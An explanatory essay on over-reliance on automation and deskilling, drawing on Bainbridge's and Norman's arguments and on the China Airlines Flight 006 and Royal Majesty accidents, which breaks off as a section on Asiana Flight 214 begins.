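# Over-reliance on automated systems, poor design and the skill of users

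## Why more advanced systems need not produce more skilled users

Automation gives a machine some of the work that a person used to do. The machine may fly an aircraft, keep a chemical plant at the right temperature, mark suspicious patches on a scan or draft a letter. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See define automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which covers both an autopilot and a chatbot. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, have studied how such machines affect the people who work with them.

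Arguably, a system can grow more advanced while its users understand it less, check it less and lose the skill to work without it, and careless design makes this more likely. Most people understandably assume that better technology brings more capable users, since someone with a calculator gets more sums right than someone with a pencil, and a person who handles advanced equipment all day looks like an expert. Yet people who depend on alarm clocks come to feel incompetent at waking by themselves, as the book chapter *Technology Traps* points out, and automatic cameras take away chances to learn photography. Few people mind these effects, but they would be more concerned if their aircraft's crew lost skills in the same way.

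The common assumption relies on what Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call the substitution principle, the idea that a device can replace a person without changing the rest of the job. They reject the principle because it works only where the parts of a system do not affect one another. For example, a hypothetical translator who starts to receive drafts from software now has to read sentences that somebody or something else wrote and spot the wrong ones. This calls for different habits and gives different practice from translating unaided.

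### The terms

"User sophistication" means what a user can do and judge. It has four parts:

1. operating the system;
2. doing the task without it;
3. knowing where the system fails;
4. estimating one's own ability correctly.

A user's skill with a system and their skill without it can change in different directions. Over two years, a translator may become very fast with translation software but slower and clumsier at translating a contract from a blank page. Only a test without the software can measure this second skill, called unaided performance. The translator may or may not know that the software tends to drop negations in long sentences. After two years of producing excellent contracts, they may also credit their own skill for work the software did.

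Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a system now does the task. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a system did the task during training. A deskilled veteran may recover the skill with some practice, but a novice who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

Over-reliance means depending on a system beyond what it can do, so that the user accepts its errors. Under-reliance means ignoring or overriding a system when it is right. Automation bias and complacency both contribute to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has worked well for a long time. Neither is limited to beginners. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that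 experts also showed automation bias and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

Feedback is the information a system gives its user about its state, actions and difficulties. A silent failure is one that the user can't readily notice, such as a fluent, grammatical sentence that is wrong. A mode error happens when someone acts as if a system were in one operating state when it is in another. For example, a driver might take a foot off the pedal in the mistaken belief that the cruise control is on.

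### Worse users and worse results

Automation can make users less skilled without making results worse, as simple arithmetic shows. Its critics often conflate these two effects.

Suppose the software is right in a share r of all sentences. It is then wrong in a share 1 − r. The translator catches a share d of the wrong ones and so misses a share 1 − d. If the translator never spoils a correct sentence, the errors that reach the client are

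(1 − r)(1 − d).

Now let the software improve twice, and let the translator relax a little more each time.

| Software right (r) | Errors caught (d) | Errors by the software per 1,000 sentences | Caught by the translator | Left in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 20 (2%) |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 50 | 15 | 35 (3.5%) |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 9 (0.9%) |

The first improvement halves the software's errors, but the client gets a worse text because the translator's attention has declined faster than the software has improved. With software that is right 95% of the time, the translator would have to catch 60% of its mistakes to hold the final error at 2%, but catches only 30%. After the second improvement, the translator is worse than ever at catching mistakes, but the client gets the best text so far. Once the software is right in 98% of sentences, the final error cannot exceed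 the original 2%, even if the translator catches no mistakes. Whether results suffer therefore depends on whether the software improves faster than the translator's checking declines, which can only be settled with evidence.

The formula leaves out the errors that users introduce when they override correct output. If the translator wrongly changes a share w of the sentences that were right, the total error becomes (1 − r)(1 − d) + r·w. With r at 0.99, a w of just 0.02 adds almost two percentage points, about twice the software's error rate without review. A reviewer who intervenes often but has poor judgement can therefore do more harm than one who changes nothing. The formula also counts all errors equally, though a dropped "not" can cost a client far more than a wrong comma, and it applies only when the software is working.

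### When relying on a machine makes sense

A fall in d need not be a sign of negligence. Suppose a missed error costs the agency 100 euros on average, and careful reading catches 80% of errors but costs one euro per sentence. If the software translates 90% of sentences correctly, carefully reading a sentence saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 100, or 8 euros. If it translates 99% correctly, the saving is only 80 cents, which is less than the reading costs, so a sensible translator would stop reading every sentence closely.

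Whether reliance is reasonable or excessive depends on how well the user's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. A person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload is too high. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the machine's actual ability, overtrust when it exceeds that ability, and distrust when it falls short.

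They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in ability. A user with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 70% of the time nearly as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Specificity is whether the user trusts the right parts of the system. A translator who trusts the software with weather reports but not with indemnity clauses has specific trust, while one who just has a good feeling about the software overall does not. A user whose trust is correct on average can therefore still miss the errors that matter, by checking the easy sentences and accepting the hard ones unchecked.

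In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is choosing to switch a system on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, and false alarms are a common cause. They trace many false alarms to designers who forget how rare the dangerous event is. If a fault occurs in one of every thousand cases, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of cases without one, about 91% of its alarms will be false. Operators may reasonably learn from experience to ignore such an alarm, but they will then ignore it when the fault is real as well.

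Designers and managers commit what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user who over-relies on a system may be reacting to a designer's or manager's decision.

The calculation about careful reading also omitted a benefit, which is that reading keeps the translator in practice for days when the software is down. In Gan and Gan's economic model of this benefit, an organization looks for errors with an automated checker and human staff, and decides in each period how much practice to pay for. Human skill decays without practice. While the checker works, it catches some of the same errors that skilled staff would catch, so the better the checker, the fewer errors an extra unit of human skill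 would prevent. The last unit of practice then costs more than it saves, and the organization stops buying it.

Their worked illustration compares a weak checker with a strong one. While the checker works, the organization with the weak one detects 86.8% of errors and the organization with the strong one detects 99.3%. When the checker first fails, the organization that had the weak one detects 75.0%, while the organization that had the strong one, and had let routine practice go, detects only 21.5%. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters and have not been observed in a workplace. In the model, the pattern does not depend on managers being foolish. They foresee the loss of skill and accept it because a better checker lowers their expected total cost. The damage is not permanent in the model either, since retraining starts at once and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points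 within ten periods. But retraining cannot help until it takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have an effect and skill shrinks by 10% per period, an organization that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with 1.372.

### Bainbridge: automation removes the practice it later calls for

The classic argument that users of automated systems get worse comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her argument has several steps, some better supported than others.

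The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and tries to remove the operator from the system by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody has planned any support for them. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic equipment and call for help or take over when it fails.

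Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill decays when it isn't used. Bainbridge describes what happens when operators move a process to a new level by hand. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and brings the output smoothly to its target, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Operators first lose their fine sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now control the plant like a novice. Worse, that person takes over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which requires more than average skill.

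Mental skill suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge quickly if they use it often, and they build a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing the effects. They don't retain what they learn from classroom teaching alone. Later research suggests that the loss of mental skill is greater than the loss of physical skill. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that disuse erodes cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones.

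Bainbridge also describes a problem that even a fully practised operator would have. Controlling a process requires knowing what it is doing and where it is heading, which takes time to work out. She reports that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine within seconds does not have that time. Retraining would not solve this problem, because it does not come from a loss of skill.

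Laboratory studies of vigilance, which go back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down instrument readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, the former accident investigator Barry Strauch reports an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better while they controlled a system by hand than while they monitored an automatic one.

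Bainbridge next points out that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. If the machine weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria than a human can, no human can follow its decisions as it makes them. At best the operator can judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That is true of the case she had in mind, a computer that runs a plant in real time. It is too strong for a translator who has a dictionary and an afternoon to check the sentences, and it does not apply where a good answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Still, checking a machine's work is a common task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes how generative AI, software that produces text, images or code, moves office workers from producing material to evaluating it. It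 also cites a 2022 survey in which Ben Green examined 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot perform the required oversight.

The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators. The plant is "riding on their skills", as Bainbridge puts it, and later generations of operators cannot have those skills. If she is right, early results overstate how well any automated system will work later, because the trial period, when people watch the system most closely, is also when its supervisors are best qualified. The more reliable the system is, the less often operators intervene and the less they learn on the job, whereas frequent alarms give them practice at no extra expense. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which is the expense that companies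 hope to save by buying them.

Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though she noted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Her paper reports no new experiment and argues from other people's studies, some of which conflict with her argument. Ephrath and Young found that pilots controlled a single simple task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched it to manual, which suggests that people can resist deskilling if the equipment allows manual control.

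Others have since extended the argument to new fields. Accounting researchers developed a related idea, the theory of technology dominance, for professionals who work with decision software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. An agent's user must follow plans, tool choices and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can read them, and must approve one action after another until approval becomes a reflex. The paper warns that novices who work this way may never develop the skills they need to supervise agents. It is a position paper, and part of its evidence on how supervisors of agents tire comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. It shows that Bainbridge's argument fits AI agents, but not how large the effect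 is.

### Norman: the fault lies in missing feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that nearly all of these problems existed but disagreed about their cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting, Norman (1989) pointed out that aircraft accident rates had fallen as automation spread, so automation itself could hardly be the cause. In his view, the problems came from machines that worked without giving people feedback.

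His main example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985 with 274 people on board. At about 41,000 feet over the Pacific, the outer right engine lost power, which tends to make an aircraft turn and roll to the right. The autopilot kept correcting for this as the pull grew stronger, until it could correct no further. The aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the captain regained control. It was badly damaged. Everyone survived, two of them with serious injuries.

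*China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of events. The engine stopped responding properly at about 10:11 and went out at 10:12:42. The autopilot could move the panels on the wings that control roll, but not the rudder, which was the control best suited to the problem. It kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, eventually by almost 23 degrees. For most of this time the instruments looked normal. The heading changed by about four degrees in nearly three minutes, which was too little to be easily noticed. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the position of the wheel, which the captain did not regularly scan. When he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, about three minutes and forty seconds after the trouble began, the aircraft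 had already banked past 45 degrees.

The NTSB's conclusion that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control matches Norman's point. But the Board named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The Board had reason to put the captain's errors first. Boeing's training manual told pilots who lost an engine under autopilot to add thrust, set the rudder and disconnect the autopilot, and the captain did not do so. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews coped. In the last half minute, the roll was also clearly visible on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and was right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was focused on.

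This refutes Norman only in part. For about three minutes the cockpit offered a single, poor cue, and a spoken or written message that the autopilot was working unusually hard would have changed the situation entirely. A good cue was available for the last half minute, but a distracted man missed it. Deskilling explains little here. The captain had never had an engine fail in flight, but he had handled engine failures on 11 of his initial simulator training flights. He had the skill but did not know that he needed to use it.

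Another of Norman's cases, a fuel leak, shows even more clearly that crews can easily miss a problem that the position of the control wheel technically indicates. In a crew's 1987 report, the second officer of a three-engined airliner noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge and mentioned it. The captain sent him back to look at the wing, and only then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to one side. A massive leak had put the aircraft out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the simulator missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident.

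Norman describes a thought experiment in which a captain hands control to the autopilot in one version and to the first officer, who flies by hand, in the other. Both are automation from the captain's point of view, because the captain is no longer flying the aircraft. Then an engine slowly loses power. The autopilot compensates without alerting the captain. The first officer also compensates, but before long remarks, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain is equally idle in both versions but in the second hears about the problem while there is still time to act, so idleness alone cannot cause the harm.

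The argument is strong, but one of Norman's own cases reveals a weakness. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain hardly ever answered callouts. The captain was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman uses the crash to show that silence is deadly even without automation, but it also shows that the talkative first officer in the thought experiment is idealised. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between thirty seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

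Norman's other explanation was that the automation of his day had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over from people in normal conditions, but it could not handle every abnormal one or detect when it was having difficulty. An autopilot that holds the wings level compares the actual position with the desired one and corrects the difference. To report that it is correcting more than usual, it would have to monitor its own monitoring. Norman granted that any competent programmer could build such a warning for one known problem, but nobody knew how to build it for problems in general. He concluded that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, because the intermediate level is the worst.

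Norman thought designers had left feedback out partly from insensitivity and partly for the innocent reason that the automation does not need it. An engineer who must build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. The lack of feedback becomes apparent only when the device fails, and by then someone else is using it. Norman wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the ordinary talk of a good crew, rather than more alarms, which go off one by one at fixed thresholds and exasperate people. He admitted that he did not know how to design it, and attempts up to then had mostly produced something like a nagging back-seat driver. His theory was hard to test at the time because no one could yet supply the feedback it called for.

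Later writers have taken up both parts of Norman's argument, on feedback and on partly capable machines. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, trace automation problems to changes in the kind and amount of feedback that operators receive. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the cockpit philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, go further than Norman on partly capable machines. Their "cliff-edge principle" is that designers should leave a person in active control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then hand the task over in one step. Until then, the sensors should inform the person, as when a car warns that the gap to the vehicle in front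 is closing but leaves the braking to the driver.

Young and Stanton acknowledge that following that advice could mean more deaths. Imperfect automation may already be safer than people, and one model they cite suggests that introducing self-driving cars only slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting for perfect ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. In the terms of the formula, Young and Stanton focus on the fall in d, while their critics focus on the rise in r. Young and Stanton's reply that such models may leave out the human problems created by partial automation is fair, but it does not supply the missing number.

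### What each account predicts

Bainbridge and Norman agree on more than their titles suggest. Like Norman, Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. Norman, like Bainbridge, accepted that reliance on automation may have eroded manual skills. They disagree about what a good display can achieve. Norman held that feedback keeps people informed and also teaches them how the system behaves. Bainbridge was less sure, because people remember information better the more they have had to work on it. A display that makes everything clear at a glance might be best for daily work but leave operators knowing less about the plant, and so less prepared for a later emergency.

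Bainbridge's account implies that people's unaided performance should fall the longer they work with automation, even if the system gives clear explanations. Without the system, newcomers should do worse than veterans who once worked by hand. Regular practice should protect people from this loss in a way that a better screen alone would not. The loss may not show while the system is running, so a study that only measures results with the system on could miss it.

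If Norman is right, people will miss failures when the system gives no usable sign of them, however skilled or recently trained they are. They should catch more with the same automation and better feedback. Trouble should be greatest with systems that are good enough to earn trust but not good enough to report their own difficulties. Norman's theory predicts little about how people perform without automation, and a finding that users lose skill even when a system is well designed and gives good feedback would support Bainbridge.

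Studies of people who have used an advanced system for years could test the common assumption that more advanced systems produce more skilled users. If these people performed as well without the system as they did before, and also knew where it fails, the result would be consistent with the assumption. If they performed worse without it while results with it kept improving, their skill would have declined even though the service had not. Researchers would then need to find out how often the system is unavailable and what happens when it is.

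Most real cases involve both lost skill and missing feedback, since a system that hides its workings also tends to take over the tasks that keep users in practice. The two causes are easiest to separate when a crew that has kept its skills works with a machine that fails without a usable sign. If the crew does not notice the failure, lost skill cannot explain the lapse. Missing feedback can, and so can the half-hour limit on human attention, which Bainbridge would have expected to matter even with a decent display.

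## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty comes close to such a test. The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the following evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. No one was injured. Tugs pulled the ship free almost a day later, and repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

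The main account of the accident is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The weather was clear and the officers were experienced. The master had been going to sea for 32 years and the chief officer for 24. All four navigating officers had worked on other ships, but none had previously served on one with an integrated bridge, which brings instrument readings and controls together at a central console. The second officer, who had the watch when the ship grounded, had joined less than six weeks earlier, so he had had little time to lose his navigation skills.

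### How the ship drifted

The Royal Majesty had two receivers for finding its position, one using the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) and the other using Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land. Loran-C was less accurate near Bermuda but good along the US coast. The crew had set the autopilot to steer by GPS, as usual.

At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the GPS antenna cable began to separate from its connector. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it, but investigators never established what pulled it loose.

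The receiver had a fallback for such a loss. Its maker, Raytheon, had designed it in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, and it switched by itself to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, course and speed:

estimated position = last satellite position + movement according to compass and speed log

true position = last satellite position + that movement + drift from wind and current

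The error in the displayed position was the ship's accumulated drift. A steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship towards the west-southwest, by 17 miles in about 33 hours. This drift averaged half a knot, while the ship was making roughly 14 to 19 knots, so its real path differed from the one on the display by only about two degrees, too little for anyone to feel.

### Why the failure was silent

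When the receiver detected the loss, it chirped like a wristwatch for one second, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" (no satellite solution, dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. But it stood in the chart room behind the console, and the letters were much smaller than the position figures, which looked the same as before. Raytheon had provided a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected an alarm to it. The display at the console, where officers spent most of their watch, did not visibly change, and the radar map still showed the ship on its planned track.

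A second fault was in the link between the receiver and the autopilot. The receiver sent its positions as messages in an industry format that had no mode code for dead reckoning. Raytheon's engineers therefore designed it to keep the label "GPS" in that mode and change a separate marker from "valid" to "invalid". STN Atlas, the German maker of the autopilot, assumed that a device with the GPS label would send only satellite positions, and that a failed one would send blanks, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. Its engineers did not program the autopilot to read the marker. They knew that Loran-C was to back up the GPS, but nobody had told them that the receiver would default to dead reckoning. The NTSB still concluded that STN Atlas should have used the marker, because the company claimed compatibility with the format.

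The autopilot also never compared the GPS position with Loran-C. Both receivers sent it data continuously, but it used only the one the crew had selected. Its only check was to calculate its own dead-reckoning position and sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. This was a sensible test of a satellite position, but after the cable parted, the autopilot was comparing one dead-reckoning estimate with another. Both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship moved away from both positions.

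The crew had some reason to trust that alarm. In earlier months the GPS signal had occasionally dropped out for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and usually set the alarm off. The officers called this "chopping", and it had taught them to expect an alarm whenever the GPS failed. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to reduce the problem, and complaints fell. The NTSB describes the officers as having then reversed primary and backup, using the alarm, which was meant as the backup, in place of the status letters on the receiver.

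### What a failure analysis would have found

Failure modes and effects analysis is a method for finding such gaps before an accident. Engineers go through a system part by part, list the ways in which each part can fail, and trace what each failure does to everything connected to it and how anyone would notice. The method was already common in aerospace. For the link between the receiver and the autopilot, a few rows based on the NTSB's description might look like this:

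| What the receiver does | Effect on the autopilot | Warning at the console |
|---|---|---|
| Sends positions that jump about | Position differs from its own estimate | Usually a loud alarm |
| Sends blanks or stops sending | Switches to its own estimate | Message on all displays |
| Repeats the same position | Position soon differs from its own estimate | Loud alarm |
| Sends a moving estimate marked "invalid" | Steers by the estimate | None |

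The last row describes what happened on the Royal Majesty. The NTSB concluded that an analysis of the whole bridge would probably have exposed the faults. Such an analysis could have pointed to three remedies: comparing independent receivers, making the autopilot read the marker, and disconnecting the compass and speed log from the GPS receiver.

Raytheon's tests after the accident support disconnecting the GPS receiver's speed and heading inputs. Without those inputs, a receiver that lost its satellites kept sending its last position. The autopilot's alarm would then have sounded almost at once, because a ship at 14 knots travels the 200 metres needed to trigger it in under half a minute. The receiver's extra capability made it more dangerous in this installation, because its fallback positions were accurate enough to keep the alarm from sounding but too inaccurate to navigate by.

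The row is easier to write in hindsight. Each company could have analysed its own product and found little wrong, since the receiver signalled its failure and the autopilot handled the failures its designers expected. The NTSB therefore recommended a final analysis of each finished installation, which combines equipment from different makers.

### The checks the crew missed

Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003), in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, used the NTSB's facts to draw a causal diagram, asking whether each event would have happened without the others. In their diagram, three safeguards failed separately: the bridge system's error checks, the depth alarm and the crew's cross-checks.

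The depth alarm normally sounded when the water under the keel was less than 3 metres deep. Crews set it to zero in harbour so that it would not sound constantly, and on this voyage nobody set it back. The NTSB estimated that if it had been set back, it could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have pressed a button to display the depth on the console.

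The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the position from the GPS receiver. The chart agreed with the radar map because both used the same source. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since the ship must have been well over 10 miles off course by then and there was no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking GPS against Loran-C.

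An automatic log at the back of the bridge, which took its speed and course from the GPS receiver, also showed signs of the failure. From 13:12 on the first day, every speed it printed was 12.7 knots, even while the ship sat on the shoal. The course it printed alternated between 197 and 0 degrees while the ship was steering about 336. The NTSB used the log to determine when the failure began and did not count missing these signs among the crew's lapses, but anyone who read a few lines of the log would have seen that something was wrong.

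At about 18:45 the chief officer found a radar echo exactly where the map showed the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. The echo probably came from the AR buoy, which marks a wreck some 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy. He told the master that the ship had passed the BA buoy but did not mention that he had identified it only by radar, and the master did not ask.

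The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket that are not normally visible from the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but when the master asked about it, first by telephone and later on the bridge, he said both times that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the US Coast Guard notes that the chart showed no shallow water where the second officer thought the ship was. He acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did not act on them. At 22:20 the ship swerved, and the master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10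 miles away. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could carry out his order to turn.

The NTSB excused the second officer for missing one warning. At 20:42 a fishing crew radioed a cruise ship and gave the ship's position, but without urgency and in between conversation in Portuguese. The position was correct, but it was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, so he had no reason to think the call was for him.

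### Three weeks of training

The second officer had learned to use the integrated bridge during three weeks of on-the-job training, two with the navigator and one with the chief officer. Those weeks also covered fire and boat drills, maintenance and his other duties. The chief officer had also trained for three weeks, and the master for a month. The training included no classroom or simulator course, and no curriculum, checklist or examination to check what a trainee had understood. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator training, but the owner, Majesty Cruise Line, did not buy it and no international rule required it. The equipment was mostly working properly during on-the-job training, so the second officer probably had little practice at recognising a malfunction.

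STN Atlas, which sold the equipment, had foreseen part of the problem. Its manual warned of the possibility that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". Bainbridge made the same point about monitoring. The manual's remedy was to automate the supervision too in the next stage of development. An automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C, which the NTSB also wanted, would have been a small part of this, so the remedy would not necessarily have repeated the mistake.

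### Over-reliance or a badly built bridge

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated equipment first, followed by the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The Board wrote that the officers were, in effect, "sailing the map display" instead of using buoys and the lookouts' reports.

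In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) retell the voyage from the crew's perspective. They object that the NTSB cites research on how automation shapes behaviour and then blames the officers for not trying hard enough. They start from local rationality, the principle that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. The second officer saw a map that showed everything in order, along with a few small oddities that look like a string of warnings to an investigator who knows how the voyage ended.

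Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that are available from data that people can observe. The letters "DR" were available throughout, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain, so an officer who went there to read the position could easily miss them. Likewise, two sets of coordinates on neighbouring receivers do not make an error obvious until someone plots them. Lützhöft and Dekker also defend the second officer's decision to reduce the radar range from 12 miles to 6, which looks careless. Officers commonly do this near land to see close dangers better, though here it kept Nantucket off the screen. The paper also questions why anyone would install an alarm that the crew is not supposed to rely on.

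The two accounts are closer than Lützhöft and Dekker suggest. The NTSB itself concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly fitted to the people who used it. The accounts do conflict on one point of fact. Lützhöft and Dekker write that the whole bridge crew knew how the dead-reckoning mode worked, while the NTSB found a lack of knowledge about it. Both claims are compatible with the testimony, because the officers knew what the letters meant but probably did not know that the alarm could not detect this kind of failure.

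Lützhöft and Dekker have the better explanation of the first day, but the officers could have plotted a second position in a few minutes. They went to the chart table every hour anyway, and the Loran-C receiver was close by. That would have been a small effort on a ship carrying 1,509 people.

Lützhöft and Dekker's interpretation is weakest for the last two hours. The bridge rules told officers to call the master if an expected buoy did not appear, and the second officer had seen the buoys on earlier trips. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, for him, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had reached its position. That may be so, but the master had asked whether he had seen it. His false answer defeated a human check that was otherwise working, and no flaw in the display forced him to give it.

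Lost skill therefore explains little about this accident. Poor feedback explains why the crew didn't notice the failure at first, and four-hour watches with little to do probably made it harder to notice. Neither explains why the second officer ignored what the lookouts told him. Automation bias does. He interpreted the lights, the missing buoy and the water to fit the map, when he should have used them to check whether the map was right.

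Like Norman, Lützhöft and Dekker want automation to indicate how much trouble it is having. That would have helped the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, whose autopilot was close to its limits, but not the officers of the Royal Majesty, whose autopilot was following a false track without difficulty. The officers needed to know that their position no longer came from satellites. The receiver was already sending that information to the autopilot, which had not been programmed to use it.

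### What the rules require now

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has since written standards that address each of these faults. According to IMO's *Integrated bridge system (IBS)*, the main convention on safety at sea has required integrated bridges since July 2002 to alert the officer of the watch immediately when a sub-system fails. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007) sets more detailed requirements for systems installed from 2011. IMO's *Amendments to Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* updates these requirements for systems installed from July 2020.

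Under the 2007 standard, a navigation system should warn when data it is using become invalid, and generally should stop using them. It should check its data against at least two independent sources, "if available", and should not steer automatically by data it cannot verify. The display should clearly indicate the mode in use and, if the system is degraded, let the crew understand what has failed and what the consequences are. Dead reckoning remains an accepted fallback, but the system should show a permanent indication that the normal input has failed. The standard also calls for a documented failure analysis and an approved back-up for electronic position fixing.

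Under the standard, manufacturers should provide training material that a qualified officer can work through in about 30 minutes. This is far less than the second officer's three weeks, but the material is meant for officers who have already taken a general course ashore, and it has to cover failures and the conditions in which automatic modes are unsafe.

The words "if available" leave a gap. In 2022 the researcher Paweł Zalewski reported that ships still relied mainly on GPS and that receivers able to combine several satellite systems were relatively rare at sea. A second GPS receiver protects a ship against a broken cable, but not against a fault in the GPS signal. In June 2026, standards were still in development for more advanced integrity checks inside receivers and for "ranging mode", which fixes a position from land-based radio signals. Both were on the agenda in InterManager's *IMO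 Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026).

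## Asiana Flight 214 and what airline pilots forget

When the Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal, nothing changed on the console where its officers stood. The pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had better feedback, because for more than a minute before they crashed, a label on both pilots' main displays correctly showed what state their automation was in.

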